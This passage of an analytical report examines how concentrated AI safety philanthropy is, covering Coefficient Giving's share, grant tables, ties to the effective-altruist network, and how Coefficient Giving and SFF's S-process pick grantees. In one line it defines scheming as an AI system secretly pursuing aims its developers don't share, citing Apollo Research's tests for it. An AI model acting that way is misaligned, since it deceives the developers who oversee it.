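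A rising HHI can also be good news. If Coefficient Giving had given nothing in 2025, the HHI among the remaining funders would have been about 2,500, less than half the actual figure, but the field would have had $157 million instead of $566 million. Grant applicants would not have preferred that. The guidelines are mainly for judging mergers, where two competitors become one and customers lose a choice. Coefficient Giving's share rose mostly because it gave more money, which did not reduce what was available to SFF's applicants.

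Coefficient Giving's squared share makes up 96% of the HHI in 2025 and 88% in 2026, so the index adds little to the simpler fact that one funder is much bigger than any other.

People who worry about this sometimes claim, accurately, that almost every other AI safety funder is at least ten times smaller than Coefficient Giving. In 2025 that was true of six of the seven others with recorded giving. The exception was Longview, at about a seventh of Coefficient Giving's size. For 2026 the claim holds for ten of twelve, but only just, because Macroscopic and Astralis would each be exactly ten times smaller if they met their targets in full. The two exceptions, both candidates for a second large funder, are the OpenAI Foundation, which would be a quarter of Coefficient Giving's size, and Longview, which would be a fifth.

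### Four ways to get the total wrong

The most obvious error is double counting, which happens when one funder gives money to another that passes it on, and both grants are included in the total. In 2022 the LTFF got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF before adding the two funders' totals. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, which has its own row. The LTFF is giving about $2 million of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million to its successor.

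Manifund acknowledges these overlaps and thinks they make little difference overall. That seems right. Even if all the money in BlueDot's 2026 row came from Coefficient Giving, removing that row and the other known overlaps would cut the 2026 total by only about 1%.

Double counting matters more for a single organisation that wants to know how independent it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a safety research group from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Coefficient Giving has also funded the Georgetown centre, so part of the centre's commitment may have originally come from Coefficient Giving.

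Multi-year grants are a bigger problem. Coefficient Giving's latest grants to Epoch AI and Redwood Research total about $138 million, all recorded in 2026. Spread evenly over the years they cover, three for Epoch and two for Redwood, they come to about $58 million a year. Large multi-year grants also explain why Open Philanthropy's annual totals used to vary so much. In 2021, for example, it made an $11 million grant, meant to last five years, to a Berkeley research centre.

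This exaggerates the share of whichever funder is growing fastest and making the longest commitments. If all of Coefficient Giving's grants lasted two years and everyone else's lasted one, its grantees would have half of its 2025 money and half of its 2026 money to spend this year, about $705 million. Its share of 2026 spending would then be 45% rather than 54%. The real figure is probably between the two, since many of its grants are short and some other funders also commit for several years.

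Unpublished grants can cause even larger mistakes. In mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public lists showed about $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund uses, less than the organisation had committed to AI safety in August alone. Manifund couldn't find the grants to Resolution, Redwood or Jacob Tsimerman's institute on those lists. Comparing the October lists with the other funders' expected totals would have put Coefficient Giving's share at 25%.

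The lists also change after publication. The 2025 total for its catastrophic-risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks this autumn, presumably because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants. Smaller funders can be even harder to track. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly totals, and Manifund's database itemises only 9% of what Manifund believes the fund has given. Pledges, by contrast, can overstate giving. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

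The last problem is that the estimates depend on which funders the sources chose to examine. McAleese wrote that his analysis would focus on "EA funds and top AI labs", so it was unlikely to find that most grants came from anyone else. Manifund wrote its bulletin for people who want AI safety money, donate it or hope to work in grantmaking, and the funders those readers know best are mostly in the network. A commenter on Jacco's historical data made the same complaint about effective-altruist funding in general, saying that many kinds of funder support charities that effective altruists like, but the tallies leave most of them out.

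Manifund's table does not include the Packard Foundation, for example, which is a large mainstream foundation. Packard's grants page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and other countries.

Grants like that would have to be very common to change the result. To bring Coefficient Giving's 2025 share down to half, the table would have to be missing about $250 million from other donors, or more than 800 grants the size of Packard's. It is surely missing some, but that many seems unlikely when so many people in the field spend their time looking for new funders.

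Manifund's *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced a database in August that makes a wider search possible. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from over 700 funders, going back to 2003, and by November it covered $3.5 billion from over 800. It draws on US tax filings, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute as well as the usual effective-altruist sources. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that the totals for funders that don't report their donations are guesses, so the database is better for finding missing donors than for calculating exact shares.

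### A conflict over the 2024 total

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives figures that don't fit the other estimates. It puts climate mitigation philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, and estimates that this was around 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

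The known grants come to much less. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building, SFF gave $41 million across all its causes, and the LTFF gave $5 million or $6 million. Longview probably moved about $30 million at most that year, since the more than $60 million it moved in 2025 was over double its 2024 figure. These add up to about $245 million. If Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave as much in 2024 as in 2025, the total reaches $290 million.

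Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, because the $168 million seems to leave out policy grants. If those grants added the same proportion as they may have in 2025, they would raise the total by $40 million, to about $330 million. That would still be $120 million short of the lowest figure the climate comparison implies.

Private donations could account for the missing money. When Coefficient Giving published the comparison, it was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, so it knew about gifts that no public database includes. Twenty donors giving $6 million each outside the listed funds would be enough.

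Another, more mundane possibility is that the article used a figure for the wrong year. The middle of the climate range, $12 billion, is about 21 times the $566 million that Manifund finds for 2025, and the comparison appeared in October 2025, when its writers would have had a good idea of that year's spending. The article doesn't show its calculation, so both explanations are guesses.

Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding depends on which total is right. With the policy grants included, it gave roughly $208 million in 2024, which is 63% of $330 million but only 28% of $750 million. The article describes the organisation and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the funding, which fits 63% much better. The 20-to-1 ratio is also hard to see as spin. The article was asking new donors to join the field, and the lower total would have made a stronger pitch because it implies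 that climate received between 27 and 45 times as much as AI safety.

### Adding governments, companies and other foundations

All these figures leave out most money that isn't charity, and some of that money pays for the same research. McAleese's estimates for 2023 can be used to reconstruct roughly how the shares change as more of this money is counted.

| Money included, 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share | Share of the three EA-network funds |
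|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF | $80 million | 57% | 100% |
| Adding universities and the US National Science Foundation | $91 million | 50% | 88% |
| Adding companies' safety teams | $123 million | 37% | 65% |
| Adding the UK government's AI taskforce | about $248 million | 19% | 32% |

The university row is the least certain. McAleese's best guess is that universities do $1 million a year of safety research that effective altruists don't fund, but his range runs from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether general work on making machine learning reliable counts as AI safety. He cites another rough estimate that universities contribute about as much as effective altruists do. If that is right, the network's share can't be much more than half in any year. The other $10 million is the annual budget of a National Science Foundation programme that ran in 2023 and 2024.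 Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of that programme's money, so the government row double-counts some funding.

For the companies, McAleese multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. He guessed that Anthropic, which then had 164 employees on LinkedIn, had between 10 and 40 people on safety at about $600,000 each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had perhaps 5 to 20 each. Including Conjecture, a smaller company, the total was $32 million, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, because companies spend far more than charities on computing.

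The taskforce, which later became the UK AI Security Institute, affects the network's share the most. The government announced £100 million for it in April 2023, and the table counts it all in one year. This is the same mistake as recording a three-year grant all at once, so the last row is best read as a lower limit on the network's share that year, given the other estimates.

Company spending on safety must be much higher now, since the companies have grown many times over, but nobody publishes a good figure. Adding about $250 million of company spending to the 2025 total would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to half. At $600,000 a person, that would pay for around 420 safety researchers across all the AI companies in the world. The companies could well employ that many between them, especially if the people who test models for dangerous abilities count.

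Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding can depend heavily on whether one adds up gifts or spending. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, almost twice what McAleese found Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in its whole history. McAleese left the gift out of his chart. Open Philanthropy gave 78% of the money from the four funds whose overall AI totals he estimates (Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the short-lived FTX Future Fund). Adding Buterin's gift lowers that share to 31%.

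But the institute grants very little of that fortune each year. Its list for 2025 has eight grants totaling $7.1 million, and counting them would lower Coefficient Giving's share for that year by less than one percentage point. The institute also spends money on its own campaigns, so its grants are only part of what it does, but for someone looking for a grant in 2025, it was about as important as Manifund.

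The amounts of several newer commitments are public. Nvidia has promised computing time for safety and security research on AI agents, which it values at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, has promised $5 million. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million (about $35 million) from companies, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and two other funders in offering up to $10 million for research on how AI agents interact.

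Adding all of these to the 2026 table, along with $7 million for the Future of Life Institute, lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 54% to 51%. This calculation overstates the outsiders' share, because it counts all of the Alignment Project's funding in one year and ignores the overlap with funders already in the table.

Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that includes MacArthur and Omidyar, pledged $500 million over five years in October 2025. Most of this money isn't AI safety philanthropy, because the coalition is mostly concerned with AI's effects on jobs, education, democracy and the arts, though some of its grants may also reduce catastrophic risks. Counting the whole pledge, at $100 million a year, would bring Coefficient Giving's share of the total just below half, to 49%.

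The right total depends on the question. If the question is whether anyone besides effective altruists pays for AI safety, the total should include governments and companies, and the answer is clearly yes. But a researcher starting a small non-profit can't apply for a share of Anthropic's payroll, and the UK institute spends much of its budget on its own staff. The philanthropic table is a much better guide to the funding she could apply for, and about 70% of the money in it came from one funder in 2025.

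## Which organisations receive the money?

At least half of the money in the large AI safety grants listed below went to groups with clear ties to effective altruism, though none of the recipients use that name. The exact share depends mainly on how one classifies Resolution, a new organisation that is getting up to $160 million.

### Nineteen large grants

The table combines seven large grants from Coefficient Giving with every AI grant above $750,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round. The SFF amounts come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The table excludes SecureDNA and SecureBio, which also got more than $750,000 in that round, because they work on biosecurity.

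| Recipient | What it does | Funder | Date | $ million | Ties to the EA network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment research | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | 160 | Unclear |
| Redwood Research | Research on AI control | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | over 70 | Clear |
| Epoch AI | Data on AI progress | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | 68 | Clear |
| FAR.AI | Technical research | Coefficient Giving | September 2025 | 28.7 | Clear |
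| BlueDot Impact | Training courses | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | 25.6 | Clear |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | Mathematics for AI safety | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | 10 | None obvious |
| RAND (Canary project) | Tests of AI systems | Coefficient Giving | September 2025 | 10 | None obvious |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts | SFF | 2025 | 2.0 | Clear |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and advocacy | SFF | 2025 | 1.6 | Unclear |
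| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Research and advocacy | SFF | 2025 | 1.6 | Unclear |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the website LessWrong | SFF | 2025 | 1.3 | Clear |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | SFF | 2025 | 1.1 | Unclear |
| RAND (technology and security centre) | Policy research | SFF | 2025 | 1.0 | None obvious |
| PIBBSS | Research across disciplines | SFF | 2025 | 1.0 | Unclear |
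| FAR.AI | Technical research | SFF | 2025 | 0.9 | Clear |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Journalism | SFF | 2025 | 0.8 | Clear |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Think tank | SFF | 2025 | 0.8 | None obvious |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Advocacy | SFF | 2025 | 0.8 | Unclear |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Policy research | SFF | 2025 | 0.8 | Clear |
| **Total** | | | | **about 386** | |

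Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times as large as SFF's entire 2025 round. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and $52 million is conditional on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. The organisation wants to use AI systems to help with both alignment theory and experiments. It will pay well above the usual rates at non-profits and universities, but won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

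Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood "runs on a $36m grant", but Coefficient Giving puts its latest support for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. The figures would agree if the $36 million covered one year, but Stan may have meant a different grant. The table uses the funder's figure. Either way, Redwood's funding has grown a lot. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million for 18 months, or about $7 million a year, and it now gets at least $35 million a year.

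The FAR.AI grant is $28,675,000 over three years, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI described its 2025 funding, which it put at over $30 million, as "multi-funder support". Unless the total was well over $30 million, this grant made up roughly nine-tenths of it.

About $6 million of the $13.8 million in SFF's rows also depends on other donors. Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the whole round, offered that part as matching pledges, which he pays only if others give too. He introduced the pledges partly to make grantees less dependent on him. Without finding other donors, MIRI could count on only about $215,000 of its $1.6 million.

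### How much went to the network?

The eight organisations with clear ties to effective altruism qualify because of their history or the people who run them. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, helped manage a fund for the movement's own projects. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, were both managers of the Long-Term Future Fund. Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, once worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism.

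Epoch AI began under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works openly within the effective-altruist movement. BlueDot grew out of a course started by effective altruists in Cambridge, and Tarbell began as a programme of an effective-altruist training charity. GovAI came out of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. These origins do not prove that the organisations' current staff consider themselves effective altruists.

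MIRI is harder to classify. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the central figure of rationalism, a neighbouring movement, so MIRI belongs to the network only if rationalists do. Palisade, PIBBSS, the AI Policy Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund work alongside many effective altruists, but it is less clear that they belong to the network. These five groups received only $6 million between them, so classifying them differently would hardly change the result.

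The effective-altruist network's share of the money depends heavily on whether Resolution is counted as part of it. Geoffrey Irving came to Resolution from the UK AI Security Institute, and before that he worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he hasn't built his career in effective-altruist organisations. But Resolution announced its grant on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers that Lightcone hosts. It also plans to give some of its money to other researchers and to "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". Readers who think of effective altruism as a set of institutions will probably leave Resolution out, while those who think of it as a social circle may include it.

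| Recipients | $ million | Share | Share without Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA-branded | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Unbranded, with clear ties | 198 | 51% | 88% |
| Unclear | 166 | 43% | 3% |
| No obvious ties | 22 | 6% | 10% |

The network's share is therefore 51% if only the clear cases are counted and 94% if the unclear ones are included. If Resolution never receives the conditional $52 million, the lower figure rises to 59%. Epoch AI is counted as a clear case because of an old administrative arrangement with Rethink Priorities. A stricter reader might not consider that a real tie, and moving Epoch to the unclear row would cut the lower figure to 34%.

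All 19 grants count under the money test, since both funders belong to the network as most people define it. But the test would be more informative if it measured how much each recipient depends on the network's money. Resolution depends on it completely. RAND's research for the US government is far larger in scale than these two grants, so RAND would not count if the test required half of an organisation's budget to come from the network.

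### What the list leaves out

These 19 grants may not be the largest in the field. Coefficient Giving's seven total $372 million, a little over a quarter of the roughly $1.4 billion it gave to AI safety in 2025 or was expected to give in 2026. It chose to publicise the largest of them in a post about its growing ambitions. It also says that most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026, so there are probably other very large ones.

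The missing grants could change the shares a great deal. Redwood, Epoch, FAR.AI and BlueDot received only about 14% of Coefficient Giving's AI money over the two years. The network's share would be that low only if every other grant went to outsiders, which is very unlikely because Coefficient Giving also funds other network groups, such as MATS. But a share well below half is possible.

SFF's 2025 list is much more complete. It has 88 entries totalling $34.3 million, with a median of about $240,000. RAND, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for Humane Technology, a laboratory at Cornell and a research group at the University of Toronto together received about 7% of the money. None of the five has obvious effective-altruist origins, so at least 7% of the round went outside the network. The real figure is higher, because the list also has many small projects that are hard to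 classify. The table does not include the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round.

Many small projects funded by SFF have no legal entity of their own and receive their grants through another charity, so adding up grants by recipient can overstate what a charity gets for its own work. Lightcone got $1.3 million for itself but will handle about $2.5 million, because it also takes in money for independent researchers such as John Wentworth. Rethink Priorities got $194,000 for its own teams but will receive nearly $1.1 million, with most of the difference going to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Counting by legal recipient would make Rethink Priorities look more than five times as well funded as it was.

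The table also omits small early grants, some of which mattered a lot to their recipients. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a post about Manifund's grant programme, describes $335,000 given to Apollo Research in the second half of 2023. Apollo had started that May with eight people, and it went on to build some of the first tests for scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. The post is obviously not a neutral source on how well Manifund chose, but it is fair evidence that a list of the largest grants misses how some organisations began.

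Governments also fund some large projects. Canada and Germany are giving C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is trying to build an AI system that can monitor and restrain other AI systems. The funding is worth about US$210 million, more than any single grant in the table. Including it would reduce the clear-ties share from 51% to about a third, but it isn't philanthropy.

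The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is more relevant to ordinary researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the project's grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million and cover economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography as well as computer science. A game theorist with no ties to effective altruism could get a grant, although some of the fund's donors are also among the philanthropic funders.

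### The main kinds of recipient

Independent research non-profits receive by far the most money in the table. Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and the larger FAR.AI grant make up 85% of the total. These groups can pay for their own computing power and work on safety full-time. Epoch, for instance, is using its grant to roughly triple its capacity and start new work on the economics of AI. The grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years.

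Universities get much less of the money in SFF's list. Cornell, Toronto and Oxford together received $582,000 directly, or 1.7% of the round. Adding two projects with university connections, the Oxford China Policy Lab and a collaboration with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley, brings this to about 4%. Coefficient Giving funds university work too. It supported Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a set of tests for hacking ability that developers now use to check AI models before release. It has also funded Georgetown, but these examples don't show what share of its total giving goes to universities.

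Think tanks work mostly on policy and security. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records $10 million over three years for Canary, RAND's project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings with policymakers. Coefficient Giving has paid RAND and the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study technical approaches to security, such as controls built into AI chips and ways to prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

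In 2025, Coefficient Giving cited conservative groups working on AI policy as an example of organisations that might do useful work but might not suit Good Ventures. SFF gave $777,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. A field with several small funders can therefore include recipients that its biggest donor might not choose, even if those recipients get very little of the total.

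Training programmes bring new people into the field. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, and SFF recommended $289,000 for it in 2025. BlueDot teaches many more people. More than 4,500 had taken its courses by October 2025, and its former students include staff at the United Nations and the big AI companies. Coefficient Giving also pays individuals directly, through scholarships and grants for people changing careers.

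Journalism is a smaller category, but it may be growing. SFF recommended $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025, and Tani (2026) reported that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement will spend $10 million on journalism. ChinaTalk, a publication and podcast about China and technology, had a budget of $35,000 a year when Manifund became its first outside funder, giving it $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024. It now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and Emergent Ventures, a grant programme outside the effective-altruist network.

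A few recipients are companies. Theorem develops ways to prove mathematically that AI-written code does what it should. It started as a research non-profit with Coefficient Giving's support and is now a start-up backed by Y Combinator. SFF's 2025 list includes several for-profit companies, such as Seldon Labs. A tally that uses only the tax filings of American charities will miss these companies.

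### Does movement building count as AI safety?

In 2025, SFF recommended $117,000, or 0.3% of the round, for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the clearest example of an EA-branded organisation. Adding the $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk and the $194,000 for Rethink Priorities' own teams raises the share to 1.5%. Classifying grants by the organisation that receives the payment would raise it to about 4%, but most of the increase would come from policy work by projects that don't use the EA label.

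Coefficient Giving also supports movement building, and the amounts may be much larger. Its fund for catastrophic risks in general, which seems the most likely source of such grants, gave $85 million in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to EA-branded groups, which is an extreme assumption, that would have been 15% of the $566 million in that year's table of AI safety funders. This is a rough ceiling, since Coefficient Giving's AI fund may also support some branded groups.

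EA-branded organisations also pass some of their money on to others. EA Funds has hired a full-time team for its new Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran the AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation. A donation to this fund goes to an EA-branded organisation first, but may end up with a researcher who has no connection to the movement. A measure of recipient concentration should count the researcher as the recipient.

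The best argument for counting movement building as AI safety spending is that it brings people into the field. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that came out of effective altruism, runs a job board that Coefficient Giving recommends to people who want to work in AI safety. If somebody finds a job at Redwood through the board, it may have done as much for AI safety as a small research grant. It would be odd to count BlueDot's courses but exclude career advice that gets the same person into the same job.

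General support for the effective-altruist movement helps to recruit people who work on malaria vaccines or chicken welfare, as well as AI safety. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* puts effective-altruist community building in a miscellaneous category and leaves it out of the AI total. A more exact method would count only the share of a group's work that leads to AI safety. If a third of the people the Centre for Effective Altruism helped went into the field, $39,000 of its SFF grant would count. But few donors could estimate that share with much confidence, so it is better to show general movement building on a separate line and let readers decide whether to include it.

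Keeping movement building separate also prevents critics and defenders from counting it only when it helps their argument. A critic might include it in the AI safety total to show how much money effective altruists receive, then complain that the money doesn't pay for research. A defender might leave it out to make the branded share look tiny, but still credit the movement with every researcher it recruited.

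### Is the network getting too much?

The network's share of the grants in the table would match its share of the workforce only if about half of the people doing this kind of work belonged to groups with clear ties to it. If Resolution and the other unclear cases count as part of the network, the figure would have to be over nine-tenths. The comparison should exclude people who don't need charitable grants, such as safety staff employed by AI companies.

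A survey that asks AI safety researchers whether they identify with effective altruism can help, but how it recruits them matters as much as how many reply. If the organisers advertise on the movement's forum, 200 replies will probably include many effective altruists. If they write to 200 people who have published papers on AI safety, they will reach more academics and miss many people who work in policy or training. The survey question also has to match the definition of the network used here. Some staff at Redwood or Epoch may reject the label, and a survey would count them as outsiders even though their employers count as part of the network.

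Network groups' share of the money also depends on how much their work costs. If they employed half the people in the field but ran most of its large experiments, they could receive 70% of the money without funders favouring them.

Groups inside and outside the network have both produced work that other people use, and neither kind's work is clearly more useful. Redwood, inside the network, pioneered AI control, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now work on it too. Liang's group at Stanford, outside the network, produced Cybench, which became a standard part of the tests that AI models undergo before release. But Coefficient Giving picked both examples to persuade new donors that its grants succeed, and two successes can't show which kind of group produces more per dollar.

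SFF's records are more useful for checking whether evaluators favour their friends, because they show which groups of evaluators recommended each grant. Every evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for an applicant. Tallinn estimates how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and software uses both sets of estimates to simulate how the money might be divided. In 2025, six evaluators worked on a main track, and three each on tracks concerned with fairness and freedom.

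Two of the main-track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, but the main-track evaluators recommended only $46,000 for it. The freedom track's evaluators, a different group, recommended $1,561,000. This makes the most blatant kind of self-dealing less likely. Subtler favouritism is still possible, since the evaluators discussed applications with one another and many people in a small field know each other.

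The choice of evaluators affects who gets funded. The Cornell laboratory, the Berkeley collaboration and the AI & Democracy Foundation received a total of $506,000, all from the fairness track. Without that track's three evaluators, they might have received nothing. Two of the three recipients are connected to universities, so a funder that wants to support more academics might do so by choosing different evaluators.

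Evaluators also make mistakes because they are rushed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who served on SFF's freedom track, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he spent far more than the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. SFF also had more good applicants in 2025 than it could fund, so a rejection is weak evidence that a project was bad.

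Grant records can show that network groups receive a large part of the money, but not whether better applicants lost out to them. The list of winners could look the same whether funders rejected strong outsiders in favour of weaker network groups or few strong outsiders applied. Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones would reveal much more.

SFF could make the comparison with fairly little extra work, because its evaluators already score applications in numbers. It could ask independent reviewers to assess, two years later, what the applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed funding had achieved. If outsiders who narrowly won had achieved more than network groups who narrowly won, the evaluators had probably been holding outsiders to a higher standard. The 2025 list has only 88 entries, so any one year would have few borderline cases and the fund would have to combine several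 rounds. It would also have to find out which rejected applicants got money from another funder.

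## Why does the money flow through one network?

Effective altruists funded AI safety work before most other donors took an interest in it, and they trained many of the people who now apply for grants or decide on them. Effective altruist funders also find projects largely through people they already know. This could be a sensible way to pick good researchers or a way for friends to fund friends, and it isn't clear which from the public evidence.

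### How Coefficient Giving chooses a grant

Most Coefficient Giving grants begin when an employee contacts a potential grantee. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff identify most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls for proposals.

The employee, known as the investigator, talks to the possible grantee and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree the idea deserves attention, the investigator spends one to three months studying the plan, its risks, and what the group would do with more or less money. This takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complicated or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

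The investigator then makes the case to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. If they approve, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to whichever foundation will pay for it. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this point go through, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone.

All this checking happens after somebody has decided whom to contact. Senior staff can reject a weak proposal from an investigator's friend, but they can't compare it with a better one from a stranger nobody contacted.

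Staff can skip the first review for a renewal that isn't much larger than the previous grant, which helps groups that already have funding. Certain senior employees can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the usual approval. But staff can also skip the first review for people who apply through an open call, so these exceptions don't only help insiders.

The specialist in charge of a field, called a programme officer, has a lot of influence over who enters this process. Helen Toner, who managed the grant process when the organisation was young, writes in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that officers often heard about projects from other people in the field. Senior staff hoped eventually to trust officers enough to check only a claim or two before approving a grant.

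By March 2017 they had turned this trust into the 50/40/10 rule, which let officers give up to half their money to projects that senior staff had not been persuaded to support. An officer with $10 million to give had to spend at least $5 million on grants that senior staff understood and supported. Up to $4 million more could go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last $1 million could go to grants that met neither test, subject to some basic checks. Leadership now approves every grant outside the discretionary pools, so officers may have less freedom than they did.

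One good reason to work this way is that an expert who knows the field can back a promising project before it has a track record, which a committee of generalists would struggle to do. Toner also thought that expert officers led most decisions at many other foundations. The drawback is that a researcher whose colleagues know the officer can get a hearing without doing anything herself, while a stranger has to find out that the funder exists and wait for an open call.

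Open Philanthropy's preference for backing people over plans adds to the network's advantage. In advice to other donors, it favoured "finding people who share our key goals and letting them work out the details". That makes sense when the grantee understands the work better than the funder does. But it is much easier for a funder to judge the goals of people its staff have been meeting at conferences for years.

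Open calls let people apply for funding even if the funder's staff don't know them. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals from machine-learning researchers, including people who had never worked on safety. But by May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff had closed one of their requests for proposals to free up time for recruiting founders. Recruiting depends more than an open call does on whom the staff know, because people can't apply to run an organisation that exists only in a funder's internal plans.

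Some of the bias towards non-profits comes from how long payments take. In 2024 the median wait for payment after approval was 22 days for an American non-profit or an individual, but 50 days for an American university and 76 for a foreign one. A funder in a hurry will find a small non-profit easier to pay than a professor, whether or not the professor has ties to the network.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation works

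SFF invites applications and chooses among them using an unusual method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Jaan Tallinn appoints evaluators called recommenders. At least in 2021, he chose them partly at random from people he thought suitable.

For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves.

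Software uses the curves to spend an imaginary budget, $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to one recommender, then to the applicant with the highest value on that recommender's curves. As an applicant receives money, the value of giving it more falls on every recommender's curves. Tallinn also draws curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs. He can review the simulated grants and make final adjustments before he pays.

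A small example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose two recommenders, Alice and Ben, have $400,000 to divide among a laboratory, a training course and a think tank. The funder trusts them equally, so they take turns, for simplicity spending $100,000 at a time. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second, third and fourth $100,000 for each applicant.

| | Laboratory | Training course | Think tank |
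|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 9, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Ben | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 2, 0 |

Alice goes first and funds the course, which she values at 9. Ben funds the think tank, which he also values at 9. Alice values giving more to the course at only 4, so she funds the laboratory, which she values at 8. Ben values a second $100,000 for the laboratory at 7, more than he values giving more to the think tank, so he funds the laboratory too. The laboratory ends up with $200,000, and the other two get $100,000 each.

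If the software had averaged the two sets of scores, the laboratory would have got all $400,000. Its average scores would be 8, 7, 6 and 5, while the course and the think tank would start at 4.5. The S-process funds both because one person was enthusiastic, even though the other saw no value in them.

Only the relative sizes of Alice's scores matter, so multiplying them all by ten would change nothing. But the funder's confidence in her matters a great deal. If the funder gave Ben the whole budget, he would give the think tank $100,000, the laboratory $300,000 and the course nothing.

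Recommenders can also game the system. If Ben guesses that Alice will support the laboratory anyway, he can pretend to think it worthless. Alice then funds the course and the laboratory, and Ben spends both his turns on the think tank, which gets $200,000 instead of $100,000. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who built the S-process, told Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, that this was one reason to let the funder move last (Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*). Habryka was preparing to launch Lightcone Commons, his own version of the process, so he had an interest in pointing out SFF's faults.

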